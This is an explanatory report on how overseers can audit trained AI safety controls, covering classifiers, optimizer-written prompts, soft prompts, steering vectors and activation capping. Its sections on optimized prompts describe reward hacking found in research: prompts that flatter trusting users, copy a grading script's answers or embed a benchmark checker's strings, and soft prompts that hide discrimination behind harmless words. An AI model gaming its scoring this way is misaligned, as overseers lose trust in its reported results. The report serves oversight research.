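# Auditing AI Safety Controls That Are Trained Rather Than Written

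## How a trained control differs from a written rule

Companies that run AI systems use safety controls, which are mechanisms that refuse a request, hold back an answer or push the system's behavior in a safer direction. Some are written rules, which one person wrote in ordinary language or simple logic and another can read. Others are trained controls, which nobody wrote line by line. To make one, a developer picks a goal that a computer can score, supplies data, and lets an algorithm adjust numbers or wording until the score stops improving. Auditing a trained control means working out what it does, whether it should be in use and who is responsible for it, usually from outside the team that built it. Validators, auditors, regulators and courts all do this work, and this report calls any of them an overseer.

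### Models, prompts and errors

Most of the systems in question are language models. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a language model as a neural network trained to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Today's chat systems are language models trained further to follow instructions. The network is a very large function with adjustable numbers called weights, and it can have trillions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes between a particular input and its output, so they differ from request to request.

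A prompt is the text given to a model. Developers commonly put their own standing text, the system prompt, before whatever the user types. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, the system prompt as an input to it, and activations as temporary results. This distinction matters for an audit because a company can rewrite a system prompt at short notice without changing the model.

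A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories. A safety classifier gives each request or answer a score for harm, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold determines the action, such as blocking everything that scores 0.5 or above. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it doesn't flag. Suppose a classifier with a false-positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10% receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96 of every 100 flags are mistakes, even though both error rates seem low. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

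Trained controls come in three main kinds. An optimized prompt is an instruction text produced by an automated search that keeps the best-scoring versions. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behavior in one direction without retraining. The third kind is the safety classifier, which includes probes, small classifiers that read another model's activations instead of its text. Only the optimized prompt consists of words. Even so, *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers on system-level instructions, found reports that automatically generated prompts can be hard to interpret.

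Developers tolerate the opacity because trained controls work well. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a model that reads a written policy each time it judges a text. According to the announcement, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled samples can still outperform this model, which also takes more time and computing power.

### One rule in two forms

A written rule such as "block requests for working instructions to cause serious harm" has a purpose (preventing serious harm) and a scope (requests for instructions that work). It lists no exceptions. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) had annotators extract parts like these from policy documents: the hazard, scope, conditions, exceptions, requirements, and the evidence that would show compliance.

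To get a trained version, a developer collects past requests, has people label each one harmful or harmless, and fits a formula to the labels. A toy example needs only three features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Let *a* mean that the request asks for a step-by-step procedure, *b* that it names a dangerous material, and *c* that it mentions a job or a course that would explain the interest. The fitted classifier is

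score = sigmoid(−4 + 3.0*a* + 2.2*b* − 1.5*c*)

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The threshold is 0.5. This is logistic regression, a method long familiar from credit scoring, and with three features one can write out everything it will ever do.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Sum | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 | allow |
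| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | allow |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.8 | 0.14 | allow |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.77 | block |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5.5 | under 0.01 | allow |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 0.08 | allow |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −3.3 | 0.04 | allow |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.43 | allow |

A request for a procedure involving a dangerous material scores 0.77, and the control blocks it. Adding the words "for my chemistry course" lowers the score to 0.43, and the control lets the request through.

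An overseer with the table can restate the control as a written rule: block a request that asks for a procedure and names a dangerous material, unless it mentions a job or course. This works because the table has only eight cases. Twenty such features would give over a million cases, and a production classifier works on free text, for which no list of cases exists.

Even in the toy example, the four numbers don't record why the control was built as it was. The −1.5 might be a deliberate exception for teachers and students. It might equally be an accident, because the same number would result if most of the example requests that mentioned a course happened to be harmless. The numbers also don't specify the control's purpose, since the same formula could sort junk mail, or its scope, since nothing in them restricts the control to requests rather than answers. The formula doesn't define *a*,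 *b* and *c* either; their meanings come from the developer's notes.

Two experiments from November 2026, both using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, bear on whether a sufficiently capable reader could work out a network's purpose from its weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the model every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text and with no way to run them. On networks that sort photographs into ten classes, Claude correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different output positions, Claude still found the two groups, but it got every pair of classes it interpreted wrong because it named them by the dataset's customary order. It also mistook a network that was 99.57% accurate on satellite images for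 one trained on animal photos.

These were mostly single runs, and *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports more favorable results from repeated runs. Claude named the Atari game for three of four game-playing networks, and in all six attempts it picked out the flattering model from a pair in which the other was honest. But when asked what kind of text three small language models had learned from, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, though only one of the three had learned from English. The results suggest that a reader can answer a specific question from the weights, such as which of two models has a named fault, but tends to fill in an answer from its own expectations when asked openly what a network is for. None of these networks was a safety control, but an overseer starts with the open question.

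### Where the policy choices went

A trained control still contains the choices that a written rule makes visible. In the usual method, as OpenAI describes it, people curate and label thousands of examples under a policy. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and infers a boundary from the labels. All the policy in the weights therefore comes indirectly, through people's decisions about the examples.

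The earliest of these decisions concern the objective. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that the social aim, the people subject to the decision and the available actions are all choices, though technical work tends to take them as given. In the toy example, someone decided that the control could only block or allow, not ask a follow-up question or pass the case to a human. Someone also chose an objective that penalizes wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing equally.

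Gradient descent, the standard training method, then goes through the labeled examples. After each one, it shifts the constant and the weight of every feature present by a small step size times (label − score), where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The chemistry-course request scores 0.43, so the weights go down if the annotator marked it harmless (a difference of −0.43) and up if the annotator marked it harmful (a difference of 0.57). With a step size of 0.1, two updates on this one example, labeled harmful, raise its score to 0.48 and then to 0.53, and the control now blocks it. The guidance that annotators work from is therefore also a policy document, and its wording matters. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) found that clear rules, along with higher pay, improve annotators' performance.

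In the same example, the control allows the request if the developer stops training after the first update and blocks it if they stop after the second. Developers normally stop when results on held-out examples no longer improve, which is sensible but has nothing to do with whether chemistry students' requests should be allowed. They may also train several versions and keep one, and that choice decides real cases. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found high disagreement between competing moderation models of similar accuracy, even on sentences that human annotators had judged unanimously.

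Of the control's numbers, the threshold most openly reflects a political choice. If the score is a true probability of harm, and a miss is *k* times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is 1/(1 + *k*). A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to *k* = 1, which means that letting through working instructions for serious harm is no worse than turning away a student. Few people would put that position in writing. With *k* = 4, the threshold falls to 0.2. The control then blocks the chemistry-course request, along with any request that merely asks for a step-by-step procedure, such as a bread recipe, because those requests score 0.27.

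*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues that engineers make many value-laden choices of this sort without later discussing them as choices, so the results appear self-evident. An overseer can still examine some of these choices, even when the weights are unreadable. Someone made each choice, and a well-run project records it in a design brief, an annotators' guide, a sample of disputed labels, a training log or a memo on the threshold.

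### Inspecting, approving, holding responsible

Inspecting a control means finding out what it does and how it came to do it. Approving it means deciding that it may run for a stated use and within stated limits. Holding someone responsible means identifying the person or organization that must answer for a choice and correct it. Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others. The table above completes the inspection of the toy classifier's behavior, but someone must still decide whether the chemistry-course loophole is acceptable. A regulator might approve a large classifier based on its measured error rates without understanding any single weight. Whoever set the threshold at 0.5 is responsible for that choice, even if nobody can explain the −1.5.

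Records help with all of this, within limits. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system that logs every safety decision with its responsibility, governing policy, evidence and outcome. The paper cites earlier work for the point that transparency alone does not establish accountability, and its own log illustrates this. A "responsibility" in the log is a stage of the software, such as admitting a request or releasing an answer. The log can show that the admission stage rejected a request and under which policy, but not who chose that stage's settings. A company has to establish that by other means.

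### Written rules are vague too

This comparison may make written rules seem clearer than they are. "Working" and "serious" are open to interpretation, and people enforce even plainly worded rules unevenly. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five AI models judge whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the scenarios, and for some, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", in more than 85%. This measure counts a single dissent as disagreement, and the rules are very general principles applied to everyday chats, so a narrower rule would probably produce more agreement. But annotators also disagreed about narrower texts in *Executable Governance for AI*. On a scale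 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule, but only 0.64 on the hazard it addressed and 0.63 on whom it covered.

Giving a written rule to a model does not settle what the rule means. Neumann and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably infer intent or predict behavior from a system prompt, and warn that policymakers who regulate the wording may get a "false sense of control."

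The trained control scores better than the written rule on one measure of ambiguity. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) scores the ambiguity of a policy on a given case as 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average of the raters' judgments that the policy permits it. The score is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If 30 people applied the written rule to the chemistry-course request and 21 of them permitted it, the score would be 0.84. The toy classifier returns 0.43 for that request every time, so it has no ambiguity in this sense.

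Trained controls and written rules differ in degree, and the written rule is not always better. Legal scholars place written norms on a continuum from precise rules to open standards, which leave much of their content to be decided by whoever applies them. A trained control's verdicts are as exact as those of any rule, but it reveals less about the reasons for them than even the loosest standard does.

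A written rule gives people specific wording to argue about. Two people who disagree about how a rule applies to a chemistry student can point to the word "working" in it, and one of them can propose a better word. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) treats disagreement among those who apply the same principles as a measure of how much the text leaves unspecified, so an editor can look for the gaps. He et al. describe how legal systems handle unclear law: agencies refine vague statutes, courts follow earlier rulings, and a doctrine voids laws too vague to guide conduct. They find that AI training pipelines largely lack counterparts to these.

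A developer corrects a trained control by changing labels or adding examples and training it again, since it has no wording to edit. The correction also affects cases it wasn't meant to change. In the toy model, the two updates that closed the chemistry-course loophole also changed the constant and the weight on *a*, which raised a bread recipe's score from 0.27 to 0.31. Anyone can calculate that effect by hand in the toy model, but with a large classifier the developer has to retest the whole control to learn how far the correction spread.

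## Safety prompts written by an optimizer

An optimized prompt is text, so it is the easiest kind of trained control to inspect, and a developer can correct it by changing a sentence. How much an overseer learns from reading it depends on how the optimizer produced it and which sentences change the model's behavior.

### How the search works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer in which a language model writes the revisions. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a set of example tasks, a scoring function and a limit on the number of runs. For a safety prompt, the examples might be requests labeled harmful or harmless, with a score of 1 if the model correctly refuses or answers and 0 if it doesn't. GEPA sets some of the examples aside for validation and then repeats five steps:

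1. Pick a candidate prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. Run the model with this prompt on a small batch of examples and record its reasoning and outputs.
3. Score each output. The scoring function can also return a comment, such as "refused a pharmacist's question about a safe dose."
4. Give the prompt, outputs, scores and comments to a second language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt.
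5. Run the revision on the same batch. If it scores higher than before, add it to the pool and score it on all the validation examples. Otherwise, discard it.

When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

In the first step, GEPA picks a prompt to revise at random from those that hold the best score on at least one validation example, after dropping any that another prompt equals or beats on every example. Prompts that lead on more examples are more likely to be picked. A mediocre prompt can therefore survive because it alone handles the pharmacist's question, and a later revision can build on it. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the leading prompt.

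One test task required a system to pass work to another model while protecting the user's personal information. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score on this task from 80.8 to 91.9 out of 100 with a budget of 2,426 runs. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a score, reached 86.7 with 24,000 runs.

### What the overseer receives

The optimizer produces a readable text, often a long one. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, the starting prompt is a single line asking for a search query, and the optimized version fills a page with headings, general lessons and sample cases. One case suggests searching for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, presumably a leftover from a training question. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a benchmark of command-line tasks. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, adding fixes for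 individual tasks and the literal strings that the benchmark's checker looks for. Those lines show that part of the improvement comes from knowing the test, which would be harder to see in a model's weights.

An optimizer can also replace the developer's requirement with a different one that scores better. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), who work at Distyl AI, call this prompt hacking in *PrefPO*, which compares their own optimizer of the same name with others. One of the others, TextGrad, changed a requirement of "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65." A language model acting as judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for such changes and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so both figures are probably too high. A safety prompt could go wrong in the same way if the optimizer banned a whole subject when the policy bans only working instructions. An overseer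 can catch this by comparing the prompt with the policy, but longer prompts take longer to check, and TextGrad's averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals.

The final text of a prompt doesn't show how the search produced it. GEPA records each candidate's scores and the prompt it came from, so a developer can hand over that history along with the examples and the scoring function. *Reflection in the Dark*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, reports that the history is still hard to interpret because the edits aren't labeled with the problems they were meant to fix. The search can also make a prompt worse. In the same paper, GEPA started from a defective prompt and lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.81% to 13.50%. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA was used to try to make a model approve of users' actions about as often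 as people do. After about 8,000 scored runs, it had found no improvement and returned the original prompt unchanged. An overseer should therefore not take the word "optimized" as evidence that a prompt works.

### Three tasks with planted flaws

A harder problem arises when the scoring itself rewards bad behavior. Biddulph and Carroll examined whether the prompt would then reveal what the search had learned, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026). They built three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring:

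- **Hinted MMLU** used multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded the model for following it.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** used simulated users with false or speculative beliefs. Stored "memories" of past conversations showed whether a user accepted AI advice uncritically or checked it. The scoring rewarded the model for agreeing with the trusting users and correcting the skeptical ones.
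- **Word Chain** asked the model to link words through common phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE, and then to criticize its own chain. A grader read the criticism and could reject a link because of it, so the model did better by insisting that its links were good.

Reward hacking is the exploitation of a flawed score. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks and trained other models on them by reinforcement learning. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the hacking strategy and whether the trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three tasks, a significant majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the strategy. Models trained by reinforcement learning that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

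The prompt from Targeted Sycophancy sets out the whole procedure. It tells the model to search the memories for how the user handles advice. If the user consults doctors or lawyers, the model should debunk the belief. If the user relies on "blind trust," it should treat the belief as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech." The prompt also lists suitable vocabulary for each group. By contrast, the models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned sorting users by how trusting they were.

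The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described hacking. After this edit, a shortened version of the sycophancy prompt contained only advice to point out the lack of scientific evidence, cite causes such as stress, and make professional-sounding recommendations such as therapy. Such deletions generally lowered the flawed score, raised the score for the intended behavior, and made the models hack less often. So at least some of the deleted sentences had been causing the hacking.

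An optimized prompt need not mention a fault that the model already had, so an overseer who reads only the prompt could miss it. In an early version of the Word Chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimization, which left the search with nothing to add. The researchers had to reword the task to demand criticism more forcefully.

Deleting the obvious instructions also left phrases that still caused some hacking. In Hinted MMLU, where some hints took the form of a fake grading script, a sentence describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy task, a recommendation to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model endorse the user's beliefs. Biddulph and Carroll expect that a careful human would notice such phrases. That seems plausible for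 someone who already knows what the flaw is, as they did, but the overseer of a real control usually doesn't know.

In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA sample outputs from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. A developer who cares only about the score may still prefer to change the weights. Some strategies may also be hard to put into words.

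*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) provides a second example of a revealing prompt, in a setting where agents could query a designated channel for information. GEPA's prompts showed that some agents had learned to predict the answer from visible features of the task, so they could succeed without querying the channel. Someone who saw only the success rate would not have known this. One reader of Biddulph and Carroll's work suggested repeating the search with different random seeds, which would help an overseer distinguish instructions that recur across runs from those that appear in one run by chance.

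### Soft prompts

A soft prompt may contain no meaningful text to read. A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, but a developer can leave out the words and supply vectors directly. The developer freezes the model's weights, places perhaps 14 adjustable vectors in front of every example, and trains only those vectors by gradient descent. GPT-2 Large uses 1,280 numbers per token, so 14 vectors contain 17,920 numbers. In 2024, researchers applied this approach to safety prompts, starting from a written instruction and adjusting its vectors so that the model would refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones.

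The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose own vector is nearest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this can produce almost any text. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large to minimize

task error + *γ* × (distance from a chosen text)

with *γ* set to 0.01. The chosen texts were irrelevant to the task: 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. On four of five classification tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy was no more than 2% lower than without the second term. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, while its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Choosing a true description of the task instead didn't help, since accuracy still fell by about 1.5% on average.

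A soft prompt's nearest words can differ from what it makes the model do because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and the model can respond differently to each. This mismatch lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model but only 0.2% in the largest, so it was easier to produce in larger models. All these models are tiny by current standards, but the explanation does not depend on their being small. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking résumés, show customers its harmless nearest words, and conceal that it discriminates against a minority.

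Searches over tokens can also produce unreadable prompts. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) studied garbled strings that affect a model in much the same way as an ordinary prompt. When the researchers replaced tokens one at a time, the garbled prompts generally depended more on each token than the natural ones did. An overseer therefore can't make such a string readable by keeping the recognizable words and cutting the rest, and has to judge it, like a soft prompt, by testing what it does.

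### Why a readable prompt can still mislead

GEPA normally produces ordinary English, but a sentence may affect the model differently than a reader expects, and some passages have no effect. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a program that shortens the worked examples in a prompt by deleting parts as long as the model's output stays correct. The program removed 72.6% of the notes on how one step related to the previous one and 45.5% of the text that stated constraints.

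Other phrases have effects that are hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. The starting prompt told the model to answer a question in a set format. GEPA added trivia, including the remark that honey never spoils, which a reviewer would probably have dismissed as clutter. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the placeholder from the format instruction instead of its answer.

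An overseer can look for both problems by deleting sentences and running the same requests again. Suppose that a safety prompt has five sentences and that the overseer tries it with two models, A and B, on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. These numbers are invented:

| Deleted | A: harmful requests missed | A: harmless requests refused | B: harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 40 |
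| 1. "You screen requests for a chemical supplier." | 33 | 19 | 44 |
| 2. "Refuse requests for working instructions to cause serious harm." | 37 | 17 | 130 |
| 3. "Decline any procedure that could injure many people." | 36 | 18 | 52 |
| 4. "Judge every user by the same standard." | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 5. "Begin each reply with a case number." | 95 | 12 | 41 |
| 2 and 3 together | 160 | 9 | 175 |

With the full prompt, model A has a miss rate of 6% and a false-positive rate of 4%. Deleting sentence 4 changes neither rate, although an auditor might well cite that sentence as evidence of equal treatment. The sentence could still matter for requests outside the test, such as ones in which users mention their nationality. Deleting sentence 5 raises model A's miss rate to 19%, even though the sentence looks like a formatting detail that someone tidying the prompt might cut.

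Sentence 2 is the safety rule, yet deleting it adds only 7 misses with model A. The count would typically shift by about 5 with a new sample of 500 harmful requests, so the overseer might conclude that the rule does little. But deleting sentences 2 and 3 together raises the miss rate to 32%. Each sentence makes up for the loss of the other, which the overseer can't see by deleting one at a time. With model B, deleting sentence 2 alone has a large effect, and the case number hardly matters.

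Published tests show similar patterns. In *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), removing or reverting parts of an optimized prompt lowered scores on average, but on one reading-comprehension dataset one such change made no difference and another raised the score by 0.021. *PRIME* (2026) reports the effects of deleting parts of a prompt for algorithmic problems on models with 8, 30 and 120 billion weights. Removing the list of constraints lowered their scores by 18.4, 9.1 and 4.6 percentage points respectively. For the largest model, removing each of four components separately produced losses that add up to 15.7 points, but removing all four together lowered the score by 38.6. For the smallest, the two figures are almost equal, at 59.6 and 59.5. Single deletions were therefore a good guide to the prompt's total effect in the smallest model but a poor one in the largest.

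Testing every combination is rarely practical. The 195-line prompt from the command-line benchmark has 18,915 pairs of lines, and trying each pair on 1,000 requests would take almost 19 million runs. An overseer has to choose which combinations to test, and could sensibly start with sentences whose meanings overlap.

### Carrying findings from one model to another

Optimized prompts sometimes work on models they weren't made for. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over six tasks rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But Gong and Wen (2026) report in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* that gains often fail to carry over to another benchmark or model. They looked for reasons in 2,095 revisions made by one optimizer. Revisions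 that added redundant or irrelevant material were associated with a 6.0-point loss of accuracy on tasks that require following a sequence of steps, but a 3.2-point gain on commonsense questions. Only the loss remained statistically significant after correction for the 60 comparisons they made. Both associations come from existing records, not controlled edits.

These studies compare average scores. An audit needs more than that, because a prompt could score equally well on two models even if the score depends on different sentences of the prompt for each model.

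Neumann and colleagues treat transfer, meaning whether an instruction's effects carry over from one system to another, as one of the main issues in auditing system-level instructions. If effects transferred reliably, one evaluation could inform judgments about many systems. The papers they reviewed often describe the effects as depending on the model, the subject area and small changes in wording or structure. They also found that most providers of the underlying models keep their system prompts confidential. The model's provider, the company building on it and the user may each add instructions without seeing all the others', so an auditor with one layer doesn't have the whole prompt. Frequent revisions also make it hard to tell which version was in use at a given time. The review classifies claims from papers published between 2022 and 2025 without testing them, so it doesn't establish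 how well any particular prompt transfers today.

Policy has so far relied on the prompt's text more than this evidence supports. Neumann and colleagues found only eight policy documents that explicitly address system-level instructions. A July 2025 US executive order lets companies that sell language models to federal agencies show ideological neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. The guidance issued that December doesn't specify how to test the prompt's effects. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives evaluators of the most advanced models the system prompt as part of a wider specification, but it doesn't require a new evaluation when the prompt changes. The review recommends pairing any requirement about wording with evidence of behavior, and standardizing particular words only if they prove robust across systems. An overseer should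 therefore approve an optimized safety prompt for a named model and repeat the tests when the company changes the model, even if the prompt stays the same.

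## Steering vectors: what can be read from a direction

An overseer can read, delete and test the sentences in an optimized prompt. A steering vector consists only of numbers, 4,096 of them for the open model Llama 3.1 8B, and usually comes with a one-word label such as "sycophancy." Because nobody can identify the trait from the numbers, an overseer has to learn about the vector from the examples the developer used to make it and from how the model behaves with and without it.

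### Making and applying a vector

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of activations for every token. To make a steering vector, a developer collects examples that show a trait and examples that don't, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = mean activation on examples with the trait − mean activation on examples without it

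While the model is answering a request, the developer's software adds a multiple of *v* to the activation *h* at the chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The strength *α* is positive to promote the trait and negative to suppress it. The later layers continue from *h*′.

Suppose a layer has only three activations and the developer wants less flattery. Two flattering answers produce (4, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 1), which average (3, 3, 1). Two plain answers produce (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), which average (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (2, 1, 0). If a new request produces (3, 2, 5), steering with *α* = −1 changes it to (1, 1, 5). Suppose also that the later layers use the first number for flattery and the second for warmth, and ignore the third. The control then lowers both flattery and warmth, because the flattering examples happened to be warmer. The vector doesn't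 indicate which of the two changes the developer wanted.

Persona vectors apply this method to character traits. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, audited vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, using them in two ways on three open models. The direct way was to subtract the vector while the model answered. This kept the score for each trait below 6% in all three models, though Llama's answers became much less coherent under strong steering against hallucination.

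The other way, preventative steering, is for developers whose data for further training might teach a model a bad trait. They add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Tang and colleagues trained the models on data full of each trait, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100% without steering. With preventative steering at the highest strength, sycophancy ended at 27.9% in Llama 3.1 8B but at 76.4% in Qwen2.5 14B. Each figure comes from a single run.

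### Capping activity along a direction

Ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount, including those that needed no correction. Activation capping changes only the activations that fall past a limit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to keep chat models from slipping out of their usual helpful character, which tended to happen in conversations about users' emotional troubles or the model's own nature. They had models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as lawyer and ghost. Subtracting the average activation for fully played roles from the average for default answers gave them a direction that they call the Assistant Axis. The capping rule is

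*h* ← *h* − *u* · min(⟨*h*, *u*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where *u* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *u*⟩ is the position of the activation along it, and *τ* is the limit. Despite the name, this cap is a minimum. Take *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 2. The activation (3, 1) has position 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so it stays as it is. The activation (1, 1) has position 1.4, which is 0.6 too low. The rule adds 0.6 × *u* and produces (1.36, 1.48), whose position is exactly 2.

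Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. They applied it to layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and set the limit at the 25th percentile of the positions in a large sample of default and role-playing answers. Because they chose these settings by comparing results on the same tests, the reduction might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

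The limit also depends on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, whereas two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969. The model's default state was above the English limit in English and below it in all 30 other languages. A cap calibrated on English would therefore alter the model's ordinary state for people writing in those other languages, most of all in languages with little text online. The study measured positions along the axis but did not test capped answers, so the effect on users is unknown, and tests in English alone would miss it.

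### Checking the recipe and the effect

The contrast examples are the one part of a steering vector that an overseer can read. An overseer can check, for instance, whether the flattering answers were also warmer or longer than the plain ones. The number of examples also affects how consistent the vector is. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors for the same behavior varied widely between random samples of 5 to 30 examples but were nearly identical between samples of 200 to 500.

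The best layer to steer differs between models and traits. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) lists layer 16 for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B but layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B, and layer 16 for hallucination in both. The paper counts layers from 1, while much software counts from 0, so an outsider who knows only "layer 16" could easily steer the wrong layer.

A strength of 2 has no fixed meaning either. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares the size of the added vector with the typical size of the activations at that layer. Adding a vector of length 6 changes activations of length 60 by 10% and activations of length 12 by 50%. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts with three small models. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell because more answers were oversteered. The useful range varied by concept and, to a lesser degree, by prompt, so a single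 setting for all requests will probably be too weak for some and too strong for others.

To check the intended effect, an overseer needs answers to the same requests with the vector on and off. The overseer should also get answers with two substitutes, a random vector of the same length and a vector that the developer computes after shuffling the labels on the contrast examples. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) ran both controls and found that the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect. But the random and shuffled vectors reduced sycophancy in 8 of 10 comparisons. A developer who shows only that steering made a model less sycophantic therefore hasn't shown that this particular direction caused the change.

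### Side effects

Tang and colleagues also measured whether preventative steering changed how often the models refused harmful requests. The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination. In Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate of attacks from the benchmark HarmBench fell from 91.2% to 6.3%, while the hallucination score fell only from above 96% to 70%. Some of the drop in attack success was probably a repair of earlier damage, since training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals and the vector may have counteracted that.

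The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied by benchmark. In the same model, the HarmBench rate was unchanged at 48%. The score on another set of harmful requests, StrongREJECT, fell from 67% to 61%. Compliance with unsafe requests from a third benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. A developer could have reported any one of these results as the vector's effect on safety. Scores on MMLU, the usual check that steering hasn't damaged a model's knowledge, varied by no more than 2.1 points in any test.

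Even a vector with no apparent connection to safety can make a model less safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a vector for conciseness increased the average success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B. Side effects also differ between models. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering against hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions in different models.

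Ong, Sim and colleagues made the broadest measurement of side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They steered about 50 behaviors in each of three models and had another model score every answer on 67 behaviors. On average, a vector significantly changed 22 to 33 behaviors besides its target, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse overall.

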